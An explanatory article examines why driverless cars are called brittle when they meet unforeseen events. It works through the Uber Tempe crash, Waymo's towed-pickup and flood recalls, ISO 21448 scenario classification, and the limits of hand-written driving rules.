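# Why Driverless Cars Fail on Unforeseen Events: Programmed Behaviour, Intuition and Human Communication

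## How a driverless car decides, and the argument that it is brittle

A driverless car uses hardware and software, together called an automated driving system (ADS), to do all the driving within stated conditions, without a human driver. Several companies in the United States and China now run such cars as taxis ("robotaxis") on public streets. Critics have long argued that the cars are brittle, meaning that their performance drops suddenly in situations beyond those the system was built for. They say a car may handle ten thousand junctions and then fail at one where a removal van is reversing out of a closed street.

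It also takes care over which cars are in question. Many cars on sale today steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the person in the driver's seat supervises. This is driver assistance, Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, and the human remains the driver throughout: whatever the system misses, that person has to catch. In a driverless car, Level 4 on the same scale, nobody has that job, so the ADS must also deal with its own failures. (At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request.)

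Public argument often treats driver assistance and driverless cars as the same thing. Missy Cummings, an engineer who served as senior safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, deliberately groups them in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, arguing that both rely on the same sort of statistical software. Her count of at least 25 American deaths linked to "automotive AI" therefore includes driver assistance and should not be read as a count for driverless cars alone.

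### From the kerb to the brake

A driverless car is travelling along a city street at 25 miles per hour, about 11 metres per second. Forty metres ahead, a woman stands at the kerb looking at her phone. The ADS must decide whether to hold the car's speed, ease off or brake, and it repeats this decision many times a second.

**Sensing** comes first. Cameras supply colour and detail, radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar times laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Not every maker uses all three; Tesla relies on cameras. The software also works out where the car is, often by matching sensor readings against a stored map. Engineers write most of the code for this stage by hand, based on the physics of the instruments.

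**Detection and classification** identify objects in the sensor readings. Neural networks do most of this work. They are programs whose internal numbers come from training on examples instead of from written instructions. After training on many labelled images, a network marks out the shape at the kerb and labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence score. Engineers still specify the list of possible labels, the score below which the software ignores a detection, and often what the software does when two sensors disagree.

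That last item can matter as much as the network. In March 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-car company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that, according to Cruise, a model had placed the rear of the bus where the rear of a normal bus would be, and had rejected the lidar data that located it correctly.

**Prediction** estimates what everyone else will do next. This is usually also done by a network, trained on recordings of how people and vehicles moved. It produces several possible futures, each with a probability. For example, it might give the woman at the kerb a 90% chance of staying put and a 10% chance of stepping off within three seconds (illustrative figures). Engineers may add written limits on what a body or a vehicle can physically do.

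An error at this stage led to a Cruise crash in June 2022. The car had begun a left turn across traffic when its software predicted that an oncoming Prius in the right-hand lane would also turn, although the Prius was going too fast to do so. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the Prius hit it. People in both cars were hurt. Cummings takes the details from a report by the car-safety expert Michael Woon, who judged that the Cruise car's original path was feasible.

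**Planning** picks the car's own movement. A common textbook form of the problem is to compare candidate trajectories (a path together with the speeds along it) and to choose the one with the lowest expected cost:

J(τ) = Σₖ pₖ · C(τ, k)

Here τ is a candidate trajectory, pₖ is the probability of future k from the prediction stage, and C(τ, k) is the cost of following τ if k happens. The cost adds up factors such as collision risk, traffic violations, discomfort and lost time. Holding speed has no cost if the woman stays where she is and a very high cost if she moves, while slowing down loses a second or so either way.

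Simple mechanics is also a reason to ease off. A car needs v²/2a metres to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. From 25 miles per hour, it needs about 31 metres at a gentle 2 metres per second squared and about 9 metres at an emergency 7, ignoring any delay before the brakes take effect. With 40 metres to spare the car can still stop either way, but with 20 it can only make the emergency stop.

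Engineers have traditionally written the cost terms and firm limits by hand, such as the speed limit, giving way at a crossing, and the gap to leave beside a person. A growing number of planners learn some of these from data. A future that the prediction stage never produces has no term in the sum, so it cannot affect the choice. Designers may therefore add a cruder safeguard, such as a hand-written check that brakes for any solid object in the car's path, however the system has labelled it.

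**Control** converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle. It uses a kind of feedback equation that long predates neural networks, and little of it is normally learned.

Tesla instead combines the stages in an "end-to-end" network trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*.

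### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

No driverless service operates everywhere. Each has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which the ADS may drive. The developer specifies the domain, and regulators can shrink it. According to the L.A. Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from the state's freeways in November 2026, and Waymo then suspended all its freeway driving. Developers can also restrict service after problems on the road. Waymo stopped service in San Antonio for five months after cars became stuck on flooded roads, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*.

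The ODD reflects a choice about how to build driverless cars. In *Where driverless cars still have some catching up to do*, the German research organisation Fraunhofer distinguishes two approaches. The first improves driver assistance level by level until the driver becomes unnecessary, and its cars must deal with the "open world" from the start. The second confines the car to a small, well-defined area and prepares that area in advance.

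Much of the preparation goes into the map. Besides the shape of the streets, it can record which traffic light governs each lane and which speed limit applies where. Fraunhofer gives the example of a 50 mph sign standing between a freeway and its exit lane. A human driver infers from context that the limit applies only to the exit. With a prepared map, the software doesn't have to work this out because someone has already entered it. The fleet operator and the city have to agree on changes for roadworks and temporary barriers.

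When an automated driving system (ADS) cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop at the roadside or sometimes in the lane. Even a trivial problem can trigger this. In February 2023, a Waymo car stood still in a San Francisco street, with traffic backing up behind it, because its back door was slightly open.

A driverless car can also request remote assistance, in which human staff advise it from a distance. In the case Fraunhofer describes, the car's software cannot identify an object, so an operator looks at the camera image, perhaps with other sensor data, and tells the car how to respond. This differs from remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes over a data link.

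### Who runs driverless cars in late 2026

Waymo leads in the United States. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and intended to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). The company works in 15 markets, and earlier in the year it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

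Tesla's service is younger and harder to measure. Tesla removed the safety operators from its Austin robotaxis in January 2026 and has since opened in other cities in Texas and Florida. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where it lacks the permits for driverless service, people still drive the cars. In mid-November, the Texas register listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles for driverless operation, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles in December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that figure includes human-supervised miles.

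Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built cars without a steering wheel in San Francisco and Las Vegas. In July it won the first US exemption to charge for rides in such a vehicle, capped at 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*).

The largest operator in China is Apollo Go, a service of the internet company Baidu. Baidu (2026) reported that Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide and driven more than 390 million "autonomous" kilometres by the end of October, though that figure may include trips with a safety driver. Its competitor Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September, according to its quarterly results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

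### The argument: four premises and a conclusion

Against this background the case for brittleness runs in five steps, four premises and then the conclusion.

1. Nobody can list all the events that traffic can produce.
2. A machine's designed behaviour covers only what its makers anticipated, whether in written rules or in training data.
3. Human drivers meet the rest with intuition, meaning fast judgement from experience that they cannot fully state as rules, and by communicating with other people on the road.
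4. Machines have no adequate equivalent of either.
5. So testing a car against listed events cannot establish that it is safe.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* illustrates the opening premise with examples from his neighbourhood of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts. (An edge case is a rare situation that a system must still handle.) When a vehicle has stopped ahead and there is no room to pass, whether the car behind should sound its horn depends on the circumstances. A soft toot will often move a ride-hailing driver who is waiting for a passenger, and a very gentle one will get the attention of somebody texting. A blast is appropriate for a plumber's van. Any toot is rude outside a home for the elderly, where someone may be helping a frail resident out of a car. Behind a dustcart the horn is useless and it makes sense to take the next side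 street, but behind a parcel van it is probably better to wait, since the van is unlikely to stop again soon.

These situations are easy to imagine, but Brooks argues that there are a great many of them, because thousands, perhaps millions, of neighbourhoods each have their own quandaries. Fraunhofer makes the same point using the term "long tail", which refers to the very large number of situation types that are each rare but together common.

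Cummings states the second premise most plainly. She writes that an ADS interprets a scene by drawing on labelled examples from its training, but "not every possibility can be modeled", so it is extremely hard to predict how it will fail. The same car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because the angle of the sun has changed. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may be worse at detecting those buses.

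Brooks describes a case where a map would not help either. He drove out of his garage to the end of his one-way street and found the only legal turn closed for construction, with a small orange "No Entry" sign about a foot off the ground. Every way out was illegal. He drove the wrong way down a one-way street, and he asks whether an empty driverless car should decide to do the same, or whether empty cars would queue at the corner.

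Such a queue would bring a police officer, who could show human drivers the order in which to go with a few seconds of pointing. Brooks was fairly sure that no deep-learning network of the time could follow such gestures. Barry Brown, a human–computer interaction researcher who has studied video of automated cars in traffic, notes that drivers also show one another what they intend by how they move, and that automated cars can miss these signals or send the wrong ones. Fraunhofer instead emphasises intuition, which helps a driver judge whether something lying in the road is an empty plastic bag or a heavy package. In the worst case, the software fails to recognise a person because they are wearing a fancy-dress costume or carrying a large box.

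Cummings supports the fourth premise in general terms. She argues that estimating probabilities falls short of judgement under uncertainty, because the software cannot assess whether its estimates are good enough for the situation. Her examples include Cruise cars that drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines.

The conclusion of the five-step argument is harsher than anything these critics wrote. Cummings calls testing, especially on real roads, the key to reducing coding errors. She opposes a ban and wants regulators to set and enforce operating limits. Brooks expected driverless cars to arrive, but much later than the industry was promising. Fraunhofer supports work on both of the routes it describes.

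Developers reply that a trained system does not need the complete list. Pony AI says that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in simulation, takes its cars beyond the limits of human driving data and solves the long-tail safety problem. Developers also point to results, such as Waymo's figures, reported by El Español, which show 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same areas.

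## Unforeseen events and brittleness defined

People use "unforeseen" to mean at least four different things, and whether anyone can list all the events that traffic produces depends on the meaning.

An event may simply be rare. A total solar eclipse darkens any one town about once in four centuries, but astronomers publish the dates long in advance, so engineers could prepare a car for it. Another event may not have occurred to any designer, tester or manager before it happened. Designers may also have imagined an event but left it out of the design, perhaps because they thought it unlikely or expected a human supervisor to deal with it. Finally, a car may detect an event, and even have a category for it, but still respond wrongly.

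One event can fit several of these descriptions, because they variously concern how often something happens, what the designers knew, what they built and what the car did. The descriptions also call for different remedies. Searching for new scenarios helps with events nobody imagined, but not with an event the designers already knew about and left out.

For safety purposes, an unforeseen event is best defined broadly, as a situation for which the designers specified no adequate response, whether or not they could have imagined it. An event is unforeseeable only if competent people could not reasonably have imagined it with the information they had at the time.

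### The ISO 21448 grid

The international standard ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns the harm a vehicle can do while all its parts are working as specified. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic parts. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), SOTIF hazards come from incomplete requirements and technical limitations. For example, a design that omits a type of road user has incomplete requirements, while radar has a technical limitation because some pulses produce no echo. Either shortcoming can remain harmless for years until a particular circumstance, which the standard calls a triggering condition, causes the vehicle to behave dangerously.

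The standard's grid classifies scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) summarises what developers should do about the hazardous ones.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Assess the risk of each scenario and change the system until it is acceptable | Search for such scenarios, and show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough |
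| **Not hazardous** | No change needed | No harm, though nobody has confirmed it |

A scenario counts as hazardous if it causes the vehicle to behave hazardously, so the classification depends on the software version. The same cyclist in the same rain may cause hazardous behaviour in one release but not in the next. Whether a scenario is "known" also depends on the company, since one company may not have thought of a scenario that another has learned about from a crash.

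*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) describes the goal as minimising the set of scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous. But as Reichenbächer and colleagues point out, the size of a cell represents the number of scenarios in it and not their risk. The risk is closer to a sum over all hazardous scenarios:

R = Σᵢ pᵢ · sᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often scenario i occurs and sᵢ is the average harm when it does. One scenario that occurs every day adds more to the total risk than 300 equally harmful scenarios combined that each occur once a year. A developer could therefore reduce the risk much more by finding and fixing one common scenario than by finding and fixing hundreds of rare ones.

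*Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which discusses an earlier edition of the standard, illustrates the difference between the two hazardous cells. It classes input unlike anything in the training data as unsafe and unknown, and input from outside the car's ODD as unsafe and known, because the developer deliberately excluded those conditions. Excluding them protects people only if something prevents the car from driving in them.

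### What brittleness means

The engineer David Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes brittleness as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" when events push a system beyond its boundaries. In his account, every system has limits, because resources are finite and conditions change, but only brittle systems fail suddenly near them. Woods calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch past the usual boundary by bringing in new resources, responses and priorities. His example is a hospital emergency department, whose staff change how they work as patients arrive, the extreme case being a disaster with mass casualties.

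Woods also distinguishes surprise from rarity. An event challenges a system's boundary because it doesn't fit the model people built the system on, and such an event need not be rare. He adds the idea of saturation, the point at which current demands take up all of a system's capacity to respond, leaving none for new ones.

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it "cannot generalize or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions". Speech software may recognize a sentence spoken by a New Yorker but fail on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. Her driving examples include lane markings partly covered by snow, a road sign behind a branch and a motorcycle lying on its side after a crash. She attributes the problem to the way vision networks learn from patterns that recur across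 tens of thousands of images. She contrasts this with how people use experience and expectation to fill in what they cannot see.

Cummings's definition concerns whether a component's competence carries over to new conditions, while Woods's concerns how steeply the performance of a whole system, including its people, falls. Suppose a car's network cannot identify a mattress on the road, but the car stops well short of it and a remote assistant guides it past. The network is brittle in Cummings's sense, but the service as a whole still works. Now suppose a power cut darkens every traffic light in a city. Each car correctly recognises the dark signals and sends a request for help, so twenty staff receive two hundred requests. The service collapses through saturation, even though the cars' recognition generalised to the new conditions.

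For driverless cars, it makes sense to apply Woods's definition to the whole service and to treat what Cummings's definition describes as one common cause of brittleness. A brittle car performs well within the limits its designers built it for, but its performance drops suddenly outside them, and nothing else in the system compensates.

Brittleness differs from unreliability. A loose camera cable may fail once in a thousand hours on any kind of road, and the camera would probably work on a second attempt. A brittle car fails every time it meets the same obstruction, so trying again doesn't help. Duplicating unreliable parts works well because two cameras that fail independently, each with probability p, both fail with probability p². Running two copies of the same brittle software doesn't help, because whatever defeats one will defeat the other.

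Deliberate attacks are a separate problem. Cummings describes experiments in which researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision algorithm then read it as a 45 mph speed limit. In another experiment, changing a single pixel made an algorithm mislabel an object. These tricks exploit the kind of weakness she calls brittleness. Attackers look for a car's weak points, so a record of uneventful driving in ordinary traffic is poor evidence of what they could achieve. Other attacks, such as blinding a camera with a laser, disable the sensor and work however well the software generalises.

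### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running an experimental ADS. It was not driverless, because an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following timeline.

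| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
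| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane |

Radar detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and from 44 mph, even gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 98 metres. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The software went wrong when it used the detections to predict a path. It combined an object's recent positions with a goal that depended on the object's label. A vehicle in a lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of Herzberg crossing the road.

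The software never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. The correct label might have helped, but only slightly, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still use their measured velocity to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

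At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to act, but she got no alert when it began.

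After that second, the car would use all the permitted braking if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact, and a stop at Uber's braking limit takes about 27 metres. The car also needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full braking at the permitted rate. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

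This is a very clear example of brittleness in Woods's sense, because the car's response almost disappeared when the need was greatest. Leaving the build-up limit aside, the car would have responded fully if it could avoid a collision by braking at 6.9 metres per second squared, but if it needed 7.1, it would have waited one second and then slowed gently.

Other parts of the system might have made up for this, but Uber had removed or weakened them. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one in late 2017. On the night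 of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

A pedestrian crossing there was foreseeable. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers "routinely", although the NTSB elsewhere writes "occasionally". Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The city had put up signs on the central reservation telling pedestrians not to cross, beside a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. In the grid, the event was known and hazardous, and Uber had left it out of the software's design because it assumed that an operator would cope.

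The engineers may not have foreseen how their own decisions would combine. Discarding old positions, giving unknown objects no goal and delaying the brakes each had some rationale, but together they produced the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to include crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Testing the changes on the crash that prompted them shows little about how they would work in other crashes, but it does suggest that an adequate response was possible that same year.

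### Phoenix, December 2023

The collision with a towed truck comes closer to a real surprise. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup, angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane, when a Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to The Drive's *Waymo AVs recalled after hitting same truck two separate times within minutes*. Neither Waymo car had riders, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

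According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions, and this mismatch caused the software to predict the pickup's movement wrongly. That could happen because a vehicle normally travels roughly in the direction it points, so its orientation is usually excellent evidence of where it will go next. A towed vehicle instead goes wherever the truck pulls it.

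Waymo called the scenario rare and the towing improper, which is probably fair, but this general kind of event was foreseeable. Towing is common, and an engineer listing the ways a vehicle can move in a direction it isn't facing would soon have thought of it, along with skidding, though perhaps not of this exact arrangement.

According to Waymo, the scenario was hazardous and was unknown to the company until the first collision that day and the analysis that followed. Waymo updated the fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, so some cars were still running the faulty software a month after the collisions. If the repair works as intended, the scenario is now known and harmless.

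### San Antonio, April 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's filing with the regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", so the event involved no such surprise. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water carried the car off.

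This is the clearest case of a car detecting an event but responding wrongly. Waymo's designers must have thought about impassable water, because the software could detect it. The company may also have had a recent warning. According to a press report quoted in *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes*, a post on the local blog Off the Kuff, this was the second recent incident in San Antonio in which a Waymo car had struggled with flooding. Even without that second-hand evidence, flooding was a known hazard because the city is prone to it.

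The reason the car slowed but did not stop is less clear, and the space for the cause in the filing is blank. One plausible reason is that a stationary car in a fast lane is dangerous, and most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through. In early May a Waymo car in Austin made the opposite error. FOX 7 Austin reports that it blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through. Software that stops more readily will enter fewer floods but block more streets. Uber's engineers had faced the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms when they delayed braking.

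Waymo introduced an interim remedy on the day of the incident, but it did not change this trade-off. The company narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. A permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA wrote to Waymo on 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026). In the risk sum, the restrictions reduce how often a car meets a flood, but a car that met one anyway might still slow down and drive in. Woods would presumably say that Waymo had moved the cars back from a boundary without extending it. But the people running the fleet adapted within a day, and their ability to do so is also part of the system in his sense.

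### One software version, many cars

Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup within minutes of each other, which was hardly a coincidence. Cars with the same sensors, maps and software version will usually respond to a strange sight in much the same way. Human drivers differ in eyesight, habits and attention, so one may hit an obstacle that another steers round.

Suppose that 50 vehicles encounter each of many odd situations, and that the average chance of a crash is 2% per vehicle. If the vehicles have human drivers who err independently, each situation produces about one crash on average, usually between none and three. If they are identical cars whose software either handles a given situation or doesn't, one situation in 50 on average produces 50 crashes and the rest produce none. With K vehicles and an average failure rate f, the expected number of crashes per situation is Kf in both cases,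 but the variance rises from Kf(1 − f) with human drivers to K²f(1 − f) with identical cars.

Shared software therefore doesn't necessarily cause more crashes in total, but it clusters them, so a fleet can look faultless until it meets a situation the software can't handle. Crashes are less clustered in practice than in the model, because real cars approach at different speeds and angles and the operator can stop the fleet after the first few failures.

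Uber's other Volvo test cars ran the same system as the one that killed Herzberg, and recall records show this uniformity too. The towed-truck recall covered up to 444 vehicles, according to KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck*. In its flood filing, Waymo described only one incident but estimated that 100% of the 3,791 systems covered had the defect. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) mentions another recall of 1,212 vehicles after a series of minor crashes with obstacles in the road. Waymo also recalled thousands of cars after several drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

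The same uniformity also makes problems faster to fix. Waymo applied the interim flood restrictions to every affected car on a single day, whereas a person who survives driving into a flood passes the lesson on to a few friends at most. But a mistake in an update can also reach every car at once.

### Can anyone list the events?

The argument that driverless cars are brittle starts from the premise that nobody can foresee every traffic situation. If a traffic scene is described by 20 features, such as the weather, the road layout and what the nearest vehicle is doing, and each feature can take five values, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. Testing one per second would take three million years, and 20 features are far too few to describe a real street.

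The main objection is that engineers don't need the list. Most supposedly novel events are new combinations of familiar parts, and there are far fewer parts than combinations. The Phoenix collisions, for example, involved a tow truck, a pickup and a turn lane, all of which are familiar.

Reichenbächer and colleagues, who work at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, are developing a method of this sort. They break recorded drives into reusable elements. At every moment each vehicle has exactly one sideways action and one lengthwise action, such as changing lane while slowing down. Equations, such as a fifth-degree polynomial with six coefficients, describe how the vehicle's position changed during the action. Software can then replay the drive in simulation. Engineers can also change the numbers, so that a car that cut in 20 metres ahead cuts in at 15 or 10 metres instead. ISO 21448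 includes such variation, systematic or random, among the ways to look for unknown scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers other methods, including some that sample interactions between features and some that aim to generate unknown, unsafe scenarios.

Combining parts also makes the number of tests manageable. Software testers have long found it useful to cover every pair of values rather than every complete combination. Twenty features with five values each yield 4,750 pairs, and a single test contains 190 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all.

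The objection is a good one, but it depends on having the right parts. If every vehicle in the stock of elements moves under its own power, no amount of recombination will produce a pickup on tow. Some failures also need more than two features to coincide. The Phoenix pickup was on tow, facing backwards, at an angle and across two lanes, and tests that cover every pair might never put all four together. Nor does generating scenarios reveal how often each one occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe the representation of those probabilities, and of the correlations between features, as an open research question. (Estimating how much remains unseen is a statistical problem in its own right.)

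A scenario is also of no use until someone decides what the car should do in it. A generator could have produced flooded roads for Waymo with water of every depth, and engineers would still have had to decide when a car should stop. Premise 1 is true but explains less than critics often suppose. Any sensible list of scenarios would have included a pedestrian crossing mid-block and a flooded road in San Antonio. In both cases, the designers knew about the event but did not give the car an adequate response.

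## Why driving rules written in advance leave gaps

Uber's designers knew that people cross streets away from crossings, and Waymo's knew that roads flood. They still had to decide how their cars should respond, and engineers have often written such responses as rules. Traffic law already contains many rules, but translating them into code is difficult because some of their words are vague, nobody can list all the exceptions, and two sensible rules can require opposite actions.

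### Words without clear boundaries

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the looseness of words in rules "open texture". His example is a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers a family car but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that better drafting could never remove all such doubts, because lawmakers cannot know every combination of facts that will arise. If they never considered the toy car, they never decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's fun, and somebody has to decide that when the case arises.

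Traffic rules are full of words whose meaning depends on the situation. A fallen tree is an "obstruction", but a flattened cardboard box may not be, and pigeons may not be either because they will probably fly off. A "safe" gap depends on the tyres, the rain and how much risk people accept. Whether a waiting car "impedes" anyone depends on what the people behind it want to do.

Engineers replace a rule's words with measurements that software can compute. They might define a parked vehicle as one that has not moved for 20 seconds. This boundary is sharp but often in the wrong place. A lorry at a long red light counts as parked, while a delivery van that stopped five seconds ago does not, even if its driver is already opening the back doors. By choosing 20 seconds, the engineers have decided Hart's unconsidered cases without examining them.

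### Passing a stopped van

Suppose a delivery van has stopped on a two-way street with a solid line down the middle, and a driverless car comes up behind it. The simplest rule is never to cross a solid line. A car that follows this rule waits until the van leaves, holding up the traffic behind it.

Lawmakers anticipated this. In Britain, a double white line marks such stretches, and rule 129 of the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line on their side to pass a stationary vehicle if they need to and the road is clear. So the programmer adds that exception.

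A rule for passing stationary vehicles would also apply to a van at the back of a queue for a red light. A car that pulled out to pass it could meet oncoming traffic with no space to move back in, so the programmer excludes vehicles that are waiting in traffic. The van may also have stopped to let a child cross, and passing it would then be very dangerous because the van hides the child. The programmer has to exclude this case too, so the car needs a way to tell why the van has stopped. Hazard lights are a clue, but some drivers use them in queues and some delivery drivers never switch them on.

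"Clear" is just as hard to define. If the car travels at 5 metres per second and spends 30 metres on the wrong side, passing takes six seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph covers about 80 metres in that time, so the road must be clear for 110 metres, plus a margin. If a bend limits the view to 70 metres, the car can never confirm this. A human driver would probably wait a little, edge out for a better view and then go slowly. To let the car do the same, the programmer must add another exception and specify how long the car should wait first. The right wait depends on whether the van's driver is walking back with an empty trolley or has just begun to unload a sofa, and on whether an ambulance is stuck behind the car. A police officer may also be waving the car through.

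By this stage the programmer could replace the list with "cross when a careful driver would think it reasonable", which is about right but useless as code. British regulations come close to this, since one exception allows drivers to cross double white lines because of circumstances outside their control. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, used the term "qualification problem" for the general difficulty that almost any rule about acting in the world has more conditions than anyone can write down.

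Writing exceptions is still worthwhile. The first few probably cover most stopped vans, and an incomplete rule may be good enough if the car does something tolerable when no exception applies. Waiting behind the van is usually tolerable, but not when a fire engine needs to get past.

### Ranking the rules

The car behind the van also faces conflicting rules. It should stay in its lane, leave space beside the van and avoid blocking the street, but it cannot do all three in a narrow lane. The conflict was worse on Brooks's closed street in Cambridge, where every way out was illegal.

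In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy accept that a car must sometimes break a rule. In their system, a rule gives each possible course of events a number, which is zero for full compliance and grows with the violation. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, so a car that has to speed will do so briefly. A rule about hitting people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies.

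A rulebook is a set of such rules with a full or partial ranking. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. The paper's example of a stationary obstacle is almost identical to the van case. In this table, 1 means that a path breaks the rule.

| Path | Car stays blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the van |
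|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c: cross the line and pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule against staying blocked ranks highest, and a preference for shorter paths ranks lowest. If nobody has ranked the other two rules, on crossing the line and keeping clearance, the car prefers c to d and any other option to a, but it may choose either b or c because neither ranks above the other. It chooses b if the line rule ranks above clearance, and c if clearance ranks higher. Censi and colleagues tried both rankings with the planner of a nuTonomy research car, and the planned path stayed in the lane when the line rule ranked higher and crossed the line when clearance did.

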